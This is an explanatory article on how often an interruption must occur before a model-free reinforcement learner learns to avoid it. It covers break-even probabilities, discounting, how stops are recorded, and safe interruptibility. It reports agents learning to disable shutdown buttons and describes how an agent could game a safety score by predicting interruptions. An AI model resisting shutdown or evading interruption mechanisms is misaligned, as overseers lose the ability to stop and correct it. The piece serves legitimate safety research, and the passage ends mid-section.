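# How rare an interruption can be before a model-free learner no longer learns to avoid it

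## What does it mean for a learner without a model to avoid being interrupted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its operators sometimes have to stop it, for example when a robot is about to hit someone or is due for maintenance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility among its principles and defines it as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. An interruption is any outside event that stops or overrides the agent, temporarily or permanently.

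An interruption usually reduces the agent's reward, and training pushes behaviour towards reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the designers reward it more. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets from going out, so training tilts it towards staying indoors, even though the designers never meant the weather to count against carrying boxes.

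The robot in this story doesn't need to understand what a shutdown is. It may be a model-free learner, which adjusts value estimates or action probabilities from the reward it has experienced, without predicting the world's dynamics or using them to plan. Such a learner has no model of the switch or the person who uses it. Rain on half of all trips makes interruptions frequent, though, and the outcome is much less obvious when a shutdown comes on one trip in a thousand.

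### States, rewards and value estimates

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state s (such as its position on a grid), takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to the next state s′. A run from start to finish is an episode. The environment then resets, so in a simulator, even if the agent is shut down "for good", it loses only the rest of one episode.

The return is the total reward that follows a given moment. Most learners count later reward for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each time step of delay:

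G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Delaying a reward of 100 by 50 steps reduces its discounted value to about 60.5 when γ = 0.99, but has no effect when γ = 1.

A value estimate, Q(s, a), is the learner's current guess of the return that follows action a in state s. The simplest learners store these guesses in a table, with one number for each pair of state and action. The agent takes the action with the highest number for its current state, except for a fraction ε of its choices, called the exploration rate, which it makes at random. Without these random choices, the agent might never take an action whose number is too low, and so never correct that number.

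Learning consists of changing the numbers. After each step the learner compares its old guess with a slightly better informed one, which includes the reward that has just arrived. The gap between them is the prediction error. Q-learning, one of the two standard rules, is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "becomes". The square brackets hold the prediction error. The maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the next state, so the term stands for the best the agent could do from there, going by its present estimates. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that the learner adds to the old estimate. The other rule, Sarsa, differs in one term:

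Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

a′ is the action the agent takes next, whether or not it is the best one. The name Sarsa comes from s, a, r, s′, a′. Both rules bootstrap, meaning they update one estimate from another without waiting for the full return. When an episode ends, there is no further reward to estimate, so the term for the next state is zero.

Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means it learns the value of the best behaviour even while the agent does something else. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, including random moves. The two methods can therefore learn different values when an interruption forces an action on the agent, because only Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate of future reward.

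Policy-gradient methods, a third family, adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't need a table of values to choose actions. They make an action more probable when the return that followed it was higher than usual, and less probable when it was lower.

These methods all use the next state, s′, only after it has occurred, rather than predicting it. A model-free learner therefore has to experience interruptions, or at least their effects on reward, before its behaviour can change.

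### How the exposed action loses

The agent can then come to avoid interruption because trials that include one yield less reward, which lowers its estimate of the action that exposed it to the interruption. Once another action has a higher estimate, the agent takes that one instead.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, describe how this could happen with a robot and a big red button that stops it. The robot sometimes tries random actions, and one of them happens to block the way to the button. Because nobody can cut that trial short, it runs longer and collects more reward, which gives the blocking action an advantage from then on. They point out that the robot need not be aware of the button, and could learn to lock a door if locked doors happened to go with longer trials.

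They also ran the experiment, using a small grid and a Q-learner that stores its values in a table. The agent earns 10 points for every step it spends in one blue cell and loses 1 point for every step elsewhere. A simulated human walks around the grid and presses the button in passing. Each press sends the agent away from the blue cell under remote control, and it has to walk back. The agent can switch the button off, but only by going to the button's cell and spending an action there. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

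When the human never pressed the button, the agent learned to walk straight to the blue cell and stay there, scoring 9,967 points a trial. When the human pressed it during training, the agent learned to disable the button before going to the blue cell, and the detour lowered its score by 22 points, to 9,945. When the human started pressing only after training was complete, the agent never disabled the button, and its score dropped to 5,655. It lost over 4,300 points a trial to some 50 presses, roughly 86 points each, though it could have prevented them all by taking the 22-point detour. A planner could have worked this out, but the agent's trained table contained no information about the presses, so it kept walking back to the blue cell.

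In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) use the same mechanism to train a robot. The reward is −1 whenever a supervisor triggers an emergency stop and 0 otherwise. They want the robot to avoid stops, because a stop marks bad behaviour. But they also show that this reward only loosely constrains what the learner ends up doing. In one of their tasks, the supervisor steps in when a landing craft descends too fast near the ground. A learner that only minimises interventions can avoid them by never approaching the ground, as an earlier method of this type did.

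An agent that plans, by contrast, can act to avoid shutdown before it has ever been shut down. The reward maximiser in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, holds beliefs and can use them to work out that it will receive zero reward after shutdown.

### One update by hand

In a smaller example, an agent chooses between two routes at the start of each trip. The short route earns 100 points unless someone uses a switch along the way, which happens with probability p and ends the trip with 0 points. The other route is slightly longer, but it goes around the switch and always earns 99. Each trip by the short route is one exposure. The interruption loss L, the return the agent misses when the switch stops it, is 100. The avoidance cost c, the return it gives up by going around, is 1. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action that ends the episode,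 so there is nothing to discount, and Q-learning and Sarsa make the same update.

Suppose that the agent has trained for a long time with the switch idle. Its estimates are accurate: 100 for the short route, 99 for the detour. The step size is 0.1. The agent takes the short route and nobody touches the switch:

Q(short) ← 100 + 0.1 × (100 − 100) = 100

The prediction error is zero and nothing changes. On the next trip someone does use the switch:

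Q(short) ← 100 + 0.1 × (0 − 100) = 90

The estimate for the detour is still 99, which is now the higher of the two, although the agent may not have taken the detour for weeks. From the next trip on, the agent goes around the switch whenever it is not choosing at random. If it randomly chooses the short route and is not interrupted, the estimate for that route rises by one point, to 91.

So a single interruption can be enough to make the agent abandon the short route, even when that route is the better option. If the switch comes into play once in a thousand trips, the short route is worth 99.9 points on average, so the estimate of 90 is too low. With a step size of 0.001, the same interruption would have lowered the estimate from 100 to 99.9, and the agent would have kept taking the short route. The two learners behave differently after the same event, with the same p, because they have different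 values of α, which is a setting of the algorithm and doesn't depend on the switch.

### What "does not learn to avoid" can mean

Riedl and Harrison briefly mention rare interruptions when discussing how to hand control back to an agent after a stop. They write that if interruptions are infrequent and the agent can easily get back to earning reward, it "may never learn" to disable the button. They do not say how infrequent interruptions must be, and it is not clear why the agent would fail to learn. Easy recovery makes the loss small, so perhaps disabling the button is not worth the effort. Infrequency might have the same effect, or it might just make learning take longer than anyone is prepared to wait.

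In the two-route example, a learner has learned to avoid the interruption if its estimate for the detour is higher than its estimate for the short route at the end of training, and the same learner trained with the switch idle would have ended with the opposite ranking. A policy-gradient learner has learned to avoid it if it is less likely to take the short route than it would have been without interruptions. The question is then how small p can get, for a given loss, cost, learner and number of exposures, before the learner still takes the short route at the end of training. There are three different reasons why it might.

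Avoiding interruption may be the worse action. At p = 0.001, the short route averages 99.9 points and the detour 99, so a learner with perfect estimates would always take the short route. The two routes average the same at the break-even probability p* = c/L, which is 1% here. Below p*, a learner that leaves the switch alone has learned the task correctly, and further training will only reinforce that choice.

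A learner may also fail to avoid interruption because training ends before it learns that avoidance is better. At p = 0.02, the short route averages 98 points, one fewer than the detour. But there is about a 55% chance that 30 trips by the short route pass without an interruption, in which case the learner's estimate for that route is still 100 when training stops. The avoiding action can also be hard to find. Riedl and Harrison note that when the button is farther from the blue cell, random exploration takes substantially longer to reveal that disabling it increases reward. This kind of result depends on the length of training as much as on the learner, so a longer run could reverse it.

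In the remaining case, the interruption never reaches the update. If the operator deletes the record of every interrupted trip before the learner trains on it, the estimate for the short route stays at 100 whether p is 2% or 60%. Neither more training nor a larger loss changes this. Riedl and Harrison's agent was in much the same position when the presses began only after training ended.

A well-known test shows how easily one could mistake this last case for one of the others. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an off-switch environment in which the direct path to a goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends. A button on a longer path disables the tile. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes this environment in a set of tests for agents built on language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications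 from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which also reuses it, gives the returns as 42 for an uninterrupted direct run of 8 steps and 38 for the 12-step detour via the button, so the detour lowers the return by 4 points. A frozen agent keeps losing a point per step up to the limit of 100 steps and finishes on −100. The direct path therefore averages −29, and pressing the button is better by an average of 67 points an episode.

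Leike and colleagues trained two learners on this grid for a million steps each. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, did not, provided that its updates used the action the interruption forced rather than the one it had proposed. The interruptions occurred on half of all crossings and each one lowered the score by 142 points, so they were neither rare nor minor, although Rainbow's final behaviour alone might suggest that they were.

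## How likely must an interruption be before avoiding it pays?

An agent that takes the short route loses L points with probability p, so it loses pL points a trip on average. Going around the switch costs c points every time. Avoidance is therefore the better action when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

The break-even probability p* is c/L, which is 1% in the two-route example. If someone uses the switch on 3% of trips, the learner loses an average of 3 points a trip on the short route and 1 point a trip on the detour.

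More training doesn't change p*. If a learner's estimates favour the detour when the interruption probability is below p*, the learner has undervalued the short route, as happened after a single interruption at a step size of 0.1. Just above p*, the detour is only slightly better, so a learner may need a great many exposures to detect the difference.

Avoidance can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails. An act that lowers the probability of interruption from p to q prevents an average loss of (p − q)L points, so it is worthwhile if this is more than c. If c is zero, any reduction is enough, however rare the interruption. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem of this kind by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In the theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press less likely, and it is indifferent between these acts in themselves. Given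 some standard assumptions about preferences, an agent that would rather stay on reliably makes a press less likely. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on would do harm, which might make the agent prefer to stop. A model-free learner can't reason like that, so a request could affect its behaviour only through the rewards that followed such requests in training.

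The off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues has a break-even probability of 4/142, or about 2.8%. Their agents used a discount factor of 0.99, which raises the break-even probability to about 5.4%, because most of the points a frozen agent loses come late in the episode and count for less. The actual probability of interruption is 50%, far above both figures.

### One act, many exposures

The detour protects the agent for one trip. Disabling the switch might protect it on every later trip too. Suppose that each interruption costs L but leaves the agent free to continue, and that γ is the discount from one exposure to the next. An act that removes the danger for good then saves

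pL + γpL + γ²pL + … = pL/(1 − γ)

and it pays when pL/(1 − γ) > c. The break-even probability is now c(1 − γ)/L. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.01%, a hundred times lower than before, because the same 1-point cost covers the equivalent of 100 exposures.

The discount factor in a learner's update usually applies per time step, and exposures may be many steps apart. With 50 steps between them, a γ of 0.99 per step becomes about 0.605 per exposure. The sum is then only about 2.5 exposures, and p* is 0.4%. If the switch works again after each episode reset, the agent has to disable it again, so only the exposures left in the current episode count.

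In Riedl and Harrison's experiment, the agent could prevent many interruptions by disabling the button once. It lost 22 points by taking the detour to disable the button and 86 points each time the button was pressed. Ignoring discounting, the detour therefore increases the agent's total reward if it prevents an average of just over a quarter of a press per trial, or one press in about 3,900 steps. The simulated human pressed the button at nearly 200 times that rate.

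### A permanent stop as extra discounting

Losses from separate interruptions can add up without limit, but a permanent stop can happen only once. Suppose that an agent earns a steady reward r on every step, and that after each step it stops for good with probability p. Its value V is the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of continuing, which it receives only if it survives:

V = r + γ(1 − p)V

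Solving for V gives r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Without the risk of a stop it would be r/(1 − γ). The share of value lost is

γp / (1 − γ + γp)

At γ = 0.99, a stop probability of 0.1% per step removes about 9% of the value, and 0.01% removes about 1%.

| Discount factor γ | Value lost at p = 1% | Value lost at p = 0.1% | Value lost at p = 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 49.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
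| 0.999 | 90.9% | 50.0% | 9.1% |

These percentages are also the largest share of its steady reward the agent should give up to avoid interruption. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1%, a safe job is worth taking if it gives 5% less reward, but not if it gives 15% less. If the agent instead loses 1 point once to become safe, and its reward is 1 point per step, the break-even probability at γ = 0.99 is again about 0.01%.

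The risk of interruption matters when its probability per step, p, is comparable with 1 − γ. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain why the two can be compared. One reason to discount is that something outside the agent's control may end the run, such as someone shutting down a robot. If this happens with probability 1 − γ per step, the expected total undiscounted reward equals the discounted reward of an agent that never stops. A learner with γ = 0.99 therefore already values the future as if it had a 1% chance of stopping at every step. Adding a real risk of 0.1% per step shortens its effective horizon from 100 steps to about 91.

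*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) states the same equivalence using a hazard rate λ, the risk of ending per unit of time, with γ = e^(−λ). A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.01. Independent hazards add, so a stop probability of 0.0001 raises the total hazard by only 1%.

If every action carries the same p, the extra discounting makes the agent more short-sighted but gives it no reason to avoid anything, because no action is safer than another. Avoidance requires the risk to depend on what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a constant γ may represent this kind of risk badly. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives each combination of state and action its own probability of continuing.

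*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who becomes more likely to end the episode as the agent's bad behaviour accumulates. If the agent's behaviour has no effect on the observer, the model reduces to ordinary discounting. Otherwise, the method estimates the risk of termination from past terminations and discounts the future more heavily where that risk is higher. In driving and simple video-game tasks, it did significantly better than methods that add a direct penalty for being terminated. Unlike plain Q-learning, it also gives the learner a separate estimate of what provokes the observer.

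### The discount factor sets the loss

The running example fixes L at 100. When a stop cuts off a stream of later rewards, though, the size of L depends on γ. A permanent stop that takes effect at once costs an agent earning r per step

L = r/(1 − γ)

With r = 1, an interruption loses the agent 100 points of discounted reward at γ = 0.99 but only 10 at γ = 0.9. If the agent must immediately give up 1 point to avoid a single exposure, the break-even probability p* is 1% at γ = 0.99 and 10% at γ = 0.9. With the same switch, user and rewards, an interruption on 5% of exposures is therefore worth avoiding at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9. If the agent has to give up the point many steps before the exposure, discounting reduces the benefit of avoidance further.

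With r and c both equal to 1, the condition pL > c simplifies to γ > 1 − p, so an interruption with a probability of 0.1% is worth avoiding only if γ is above 0.999. Such sharp switches in optimal behaviour are normal. Dewanto and Gallagher recount a 1960s result that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, the range of discount factors divides into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal behaviour. Above some critical discount factor, the optimal behaviour stops changing.

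Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar prove a theorem about reward functions under which shutting down is the best action. If the reward for being shut down is swapped with the reward of a state that the agent can keep returning to, shutting down is no longer best, provided γ is high enough. They conclude that an agent in an unfamiliar situation can be very likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption behind that conclusion, that training leaves an agent equally likely to pursue any reward function that fits its training data. This criticism of the conclusion about likelihood seems fair, but it doesn't affect the role of γ, and in the examples here the designers fix the reward anyway.

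The extreme case is a learner that maximises average reward per step over an unlimited run, with no discounting. If each step carries any risk of a permanent stop, the stop eventually happens and the long-run average falls to zero. Losing some reward once to avoid the stop does not change the long-run average, so p* is zero. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaches the related result that, for reward functions in general, behaviour that maximises average reward tends to avoid states in which the agent has shut down. In the game Pac-Man, such behaviour tends to avoid dying immediately, although most of the reward functions considered look nothing like the game's own score.

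### Interruptions that only pause the agent

A learner loses much less reward from a short pause than from a permanent stop, and the loss is less sensitive to γ. At 1 point per step, a ten-step pause loses about 9.6 points when γ = 0.99 and 6.5 when γ = 0.9. If avoiding the pause means giving up 1 point, p* is about 10% at γ = 0.99 and 15% at γ = 0.9.

Orseau and Armstrong use an even milder interruption in one of their proofs. Their agent can stay in a safe state and earn a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a second state and earn 1 for the move and 1 for each step it stays there. In the second state, an operator may override its action. The forced action earns nothing and returns the agent to the safe state, where it can try again. At γ = 0.5, staying safe is worth 1.8, and moving is worth 2 if the operator never intervenes. Once the chance of an override reaches 50%, moving is worth less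 than 1.75, so the agent does better by giving up 0.1 per step to avoid interruption.

The example was meant to show only that avoiding interruption can be the better course, but it also gives the override probability at which the two courses are equally good. That probability is 1/(9γ), which is about 22% at γ = 0.5 and about 11% at γ = 0.99. It only halves while the effective horizon grows from 2 steps to 100, because each override wastes a single step and leaves the rest of the future intact.

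With a higher γ, an agent will give up more reward to prevent a permanent stop, but less to prevent a pause that only delays a reward. A 50-step delay reduces the value of a reward by about 40% at γ = 0.99 and by over 99% at γ = 0.9, provided that the reward still arrives before the episode ends.

### When stopping costs nothing, or pays

Designers can also try to reduce L to zero. Riedl and Harrison propose moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it continues to collect reward as if it had not been interrupted. If the simulated reward matches what the agent would otherwise have earned, L = 0, and an agent that gives up any reward to avoid interruption ends up with less overall, whatever the value of p.

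That last condition can fail. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an AI system that receives, on shutting down, exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. If avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, the system lets itself be shut down. But it might find a use for the button's parts or computing resources, which would make avoidance slightly beneficial. With L = 0, the condition pL > c reduces to 0 > c, so whether the system avoids the button depends on the sign of c and not on the probability of interruption.

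L can also be negative. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that, for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state that yields zero reward forever. Such an agent avoids certain death if its rewards lie between 0 and 1, but seeks death if they are negative, because zero is then the best it can get. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier construction that deliberately makes every reward negative except the zero for shutting down, so that the optimal agent seeks shutdown.

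Q-learning and Sarsa both assign a value of zero to whatever follows the end of an episode. If only an interruption could end the run, subtracting 2 points from the reward on every step would not change the ranking of uninterrupted behaviours. But a steady reward of 1 would become −1, and at γ = 0.99 a permanent stop would change from a loss of 100 to a gain of 100, so the agent would do better to walk into the switch than to avoid it.

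## Does the interruption enter the learner's value estimates at all?

The break-even probability c/L predicts behaviour only if the loss L reaches the learner's update. Whether it does depends on how the software records the interruption. With some recording methods the recorded loss is zero, so no value of p will teach the learner to avoid the switch.

### One stop, six records

The options differ only when a trip has more than one step, so suppose that the short route takes two. Taking the short route leads the agent to a corridor and earns nothing. Walking on from there earns 100. With probability p, someone uses the switch while the agent is in the corridor, and the trip ends with 0 points. The detour still earns 99, and there is no discounting. After long training with the switch unused, the estimates for taking the short route and for walking on are both 100.

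If the software records the stop as an ordinary transition, in which the agent walked on and earned 0, the estimate for walking on moves towards 100(1 − p). The estimate for the short route bootstraps from that one, so it falls too. At p = 2%, both estimates average 98, so the detour is better.

The software can also treat the corridor as a terminal state, so the episode ends there after the agent takes the short route and earns 0. The next-state term is then zero, and the estimate for the short route again averages 98 over many trips.

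These two records lead to different behaviour if the agent can resume. Suppose the operator only pauses the robot, which then finishes the trip and earns 95. An ordinary transition leads to a paused state worth 95, so L is 5 and p* is 20%. A terminal record still sets L to 100 and p* to 1%. With a pause on 3% of trips, the learner with the terminal record goes around the switch even though the short route is better.

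A third possibility is to record the stop as a time limit, meaning that the trip could have continued but the software cut it off. The learner then adds its estimate for the corridor to the reward so far. The target for the short route is 0 + 100, so the prediction error is zero and the learner's estimate for that route stays the same.

Alternatively, the software can record that the agent was in the corridor, the operator forced it to take the action "stop", and it earned 0. This lowers only the estimate for stopping. Q-learning's target for the short route uses the best action available in the corridor, which is still walking on, so the target stays at 100. Sarsa's target uses the action that came next, so it is 0 on a share p of trips. If the software instead stores the action the agent had chosen, it treats the stop as a result of walking on, and Q-learning's estimate falls as well.

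Finally, the operator can delete the trip, in which case there is no update.

| How the software records the stop | Loss in Q-learning's estimate | Loss in Sarsa's estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary transition | 100 | 100 |
| Terminal state | 100 | 100 |
| Time limit, with bootstrapping | 0 | 0 |
| Forced action, stored as executed | 0 | 100 |
| Forced action, stored as the agent's own choice | 100 | 100 |
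| Deleted trip | 0 | 0 |

Where the loss is zero, the condition pL > c becomes 0 > 1, which is false for any interruption probability. If someone uses the switch on 60% of trips, the short route earns 40 points on average, but a Q-learner with correctly stored forced actions still values it at 100. It therefore keeps taking the short route and earns an average of 59 points less per trip than it would on the detour.

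A partial fix only raises the break-even probability, p*. If the software records nine in ten stops as time limits and the rest as terminal states, the average recorded loss is 10 points, and p* rises from 1% to 10%.

### Bootstrapping past the stop

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for telling real endings from artificial ones. The target for an update is

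r, if the environment itself ends the episode

r + γv(s′), otherwise, including when time runs out

where v(s′) is the learner's estimate of the value of the next state. Researchers often cut training episodes short just to give the agent more varied experience. Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat these cuts as real endings. They recommend bootstrapping at a time limit and, more generally, at any stop that the environment didn't cause. An operator's switch fits that description if the designers regard the operator as external to the task.

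They tested the rule with a Q-learner on a small grid that had one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move cost 1 point, and each episode ended after three steps. In cells that weren't next to a goal, a third of the recorded moves ran into the time limit. If those moves count as real endings, then at γ = 0.99 a cell two steps from the larger goal is worth

⅔ × (−1 + 0.99 × 49) + ⅓ × (−1) ≈ 31.3

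With bootstrapping it is worth about 47.5. The learner that treated timeouts as endings always headed for the nearest goal, while the one that bootstrapped headed for the more rewarding goal. The agent couldn't have prevented the timeout by avoiding anything, but how the software recorded it still changed where the agent went.

The rule also works for larger learners. Pardo and colleagues used a policy-gradient method with bootstrapping to train a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits on other simulated robots, especially those that reach the limit more often.

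The default limit in those robot tasks is 1,000 steps. If a learner can't observe how much time has passed and its situation looks much the same throughout an episode, recording the limit as a real ending has the same effect as a stop probability of 0.1% per step. At γ = 0.99, that removes about 9% of the value of a steady reward. A rare stop can therefore distort the estimates noticeably, solely because of how it is recorded.

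Bootstrapping removes the loss only if the learner has a sensible estimate for the state in which the stop occurred. In the two-step example, that estimate comes from trips on which the agent walked on and collected its 100 points, and there are plenty of these when only 2% of trips are stopped. If the switch cut off every trip, the estimate for walking on would stay at its starting value.

A similar problem arises if the software stores the next state as "switched off" instead of "in the corridor". The agent never acts from the switched-off state, so a tabular learner never updates that state's value. If the table's values start at zero, the target for the short route is 0 + 0, and the full loss of 100 reappears even though the software labelled the stop as a time limit.

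When a time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues would keep the zero at the end and let the agent observe how much time remains. Similarly, if a stop means that the robot earns nothing more, and the designers want the robot to take that into account, recording the stop as terminal is accurate.

### Forced actions and safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. Their interruption scheme has three parts. A function I gives the chance, between 0 and 1, that an interruption should start in a given situation, for example at the edge of a cliff or after an operator has sent a stop signal. An interruption policy chooses the actions while the interruption lasts. A number θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the interruption takes effect. The probability of executing action a in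 situation s is

θI(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a | s)

where π is the agent's own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and π_INT is the interruption policy. Neither θ nor I measures how often people press the button. They measure how reliably the agent gives way once someone has pressed it, and Orseau and Armstrong count them as part of the agent.

An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, its own policy becomes optimal for a future without interruptions. For every function I and every interruption policy, this must hold for some sequence of θ that rises to 1. The strong version requires the shortfall in value to tend to zero, while the weak version requires this only of its average over time. The definition rules out seeking interruptions as well as avoiding them.

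Q-learning meets the strong version because its update uses the value of the best next action, and forcing the agent to do something else doesn't change which action is best. Ordinary Sarsa doesn't meet even the weak version, because it learns the value of behavior that mixes its own actions with the forced ones.

The proof for Sarsa uses the two-state problem. An agent can earn 0.9 per step in a safe state or 1 per step in a state from which an operator may send it back. At γ = 0.5, Q-learning's estimate for moving out of the safe state converges to 2, however often the operator intervenes. Its estimate for staying one more step and then moving is 1.9, so the agent moves.

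Sarsa's value estimates include the effect of the overrides. At an override probability of 50%, moving once and then staying in the safe state after any override is worth about 1.63, while staying in the safe state throughout is worth 1.8. The value of moving falls to 1.45 as the override probability approaches 100%. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the safe state, which is worth 0.2 less than the best uninterrupted behaviour, and more training does not reduce this difference.

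A small change to Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, fixes this. When an interruption occurs, the update draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced action. In the corridor, the target for the short route then uses the value of walking on, except when the policy occasionally picks a random action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe Sarsa is also safely interruptible.

The proofs assume finitely many states, bounded rewards, and an agent that can get from any state to any other. Step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that the learner can always correct its estimates. The probability that the agent chooses at random must fall to zero over time, yet the agent must still try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions. Constant interruption in some state could make that impossible, so θ must start below 1.

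One schedule that works sets the exploration rate on the nth visit to a state to 1/√n and θ to 1 − 1/√n. The agent then explores without interruption at a rate of at least 1/n. These rates sum to infinity over all visits, but the sum can grow very slowly. With two actions and I = 1, an agent can expect to try its less favoured action by free exploration only about five times in the first 10,000 visits, and the next five tries would take over 200 million visits. If I is 1%, the agent keeps control at least 99% of the time and can expect about 98 such tries in the first 10,000 visits.

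Rare interruptions therefore make the theorem's conditions easier to satisfy, but the guarantee still applies only in the long run. Early in training, a Q-learner may prefer the detour because it hasn't yet learned the value of walking on.

The theorem also depends on how interruptions are recorded. Riedl and Harrison's agent, a Q-learner, learned to disable its button. This is consistent with the theorem if the agent's updates treated moves made under remote control as effects of the actions it had chosen itself, since those moves would then be ordinary transitions.

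Longer returns can also bring the loss back into the value estimates. Some versions of Q-learning add up the actual rewards from several steps before they bootstrap. With a two-step return, the target for the short route after a forced stop is 0 + 0, because the trip ends before the learner can use its estimate for walking on. Leike and colleagues switched off multi-step returns in Rainbow, their neural-network Q-learner, for a similar reason. In another of their environments, three-step returns let Rainbow quickly learn to avoid an object that interfered with its later actions.

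Orseau and Armstrong extend the weak version of their result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether policy-search methods, including policy gradients, are easy to make safely interruptible. They also set aside scheduled interruptions, such as a stop at 2 a.m. every night, because the agent should prepare for them by bringing its work to a suitable point.

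### Deleting interrupted trips

Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias, even though it looks like the simplest way to make the recorded loss zero. Developers sometimes do something similar when they mask cut-off answers while training language models.

The problem arises when interruptions coincide with something else that affects the reward. Suppose an obstacle blocks the corridor on 10% of trips. If nobody interfered, the agent would scrape past it and earn 20 points instead of 100, so the short route would average 92 and the detour would be better. But an operator stops the agent on nearly every blocked trip and deletes the record, which removes the evidence about the obstacle as well as the interruption. Almost all the remaining trips earned 100, so the estimate for the short route is close to 100 and the agent keeps taking it.

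A forced-action record can separate the effect of the obstacle from that of the switch if the agent can see the obstacle, because the table then has separate entries for a clear corridor and a blocked one. On the few blocked trips when the operator doesn't intervene, the learner finds out that walking on earns 20. After that, every trip into a blocked corridor gives Q-learning a target of 20 for the short route, even if the operator stops the agent there. The estimate for the short route settles at 92, and the agent takes the detour because of the obstacle, not the switch.

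If the agent can't see the obstacle, recording the forced action has the same weakness as deletion. The learner has only one entry for the corridor, and the corridor is clear on nearly all the trips when it walks on. Orseau and Armstrong exclude this case from their proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa by assuming that the chance of interruption depends only on the state the agent observes.

The code that Leike and colleagues released includes a similar warning about their safety score. For simplicity, the score counts reward only from uninterrupted episodes. An agent that could predict interruptions could take the short path when none was coming, disable the switch when one was, and still get a perfect score. According to a comment in the code, a better score would add the reward up to the interruption to the reward of the best path from there. This is close to how a learner estimates value when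 it bootstraps past an interruption.

### The off-switch grid, step by step

In the off-switch environment of Leike and colleagues, the agent takes one step down into a narrow warehouse corridor. If it then turns left, it crosses the interruption tile on its way to the goal. If it instead continues down two cells, it reaches the button that disables the tile and must then walk two cells back. This detour adds four steps and has no other penalty.

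The program determines at the start of each episode whether the tile will freeze the agent. If so, it replaces every action the agent proposes on the tile with "up". A wall above the tile keeps the agent in place. The agent reaches the tile in three steps on the direct path, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a single interruption there produces 97 records of the agent bumping into the wall.

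This explains why Rainbow's result depended on a detail of the implementation. If the software stores "up", the executed action, the estimate for going up from the tile falls, while the estimate for going left still reflects the episodes in which the agent got through. Q-learning uses the better of the two, so the tile keeps its value and pressing the button only wastes four steps. If the software stores "left", the action the agent proposed, being stuck appears to result from going left. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation slightly to store the executed action. An off-policy agent that stored the proposed action instead would have had a reason to press the button.

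The researchers trained both algorithms with small neural networks, using 20 random seeds for each, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because training was unstable. Rainbow's share of random choices fell from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 of its million steps. A2C, the policy-gradient method that learned to press the button, updates its policy using the rewards that follow the freeze, so the interruption does affect what it learns.

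The returns in the code confirm that the break-even probability is about 2.8% without discounting. At the discount factor used in training, it is 5.4% if nothing after the hundredth step counts.

But the code marks an episode that reaches the 100-step limit as cut off rather than finished. If a learner that counts the freeze bootstraps at that point, it values the frozen state as if the agent would lose a point per step forever. An interrupted episode is then worth −100 at γ = 0.99, instead of about −63, and p* falls to about 3.9%. Bootstrapping removed the loss in the corridor example, but it increases the loss here because the agent is already stuck and losing points when it reaches the time limit. The actual probability of 50% was 9 to 18 times the break-even probability, depending on which of the three figures is used.

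### Why "on-policy" does not predict avoidance

Leike and colleagues linked the difference between their two learners to one being off-policy and the other on-policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction isn't enough to determine whether an interruption enters a learner's value estimates.

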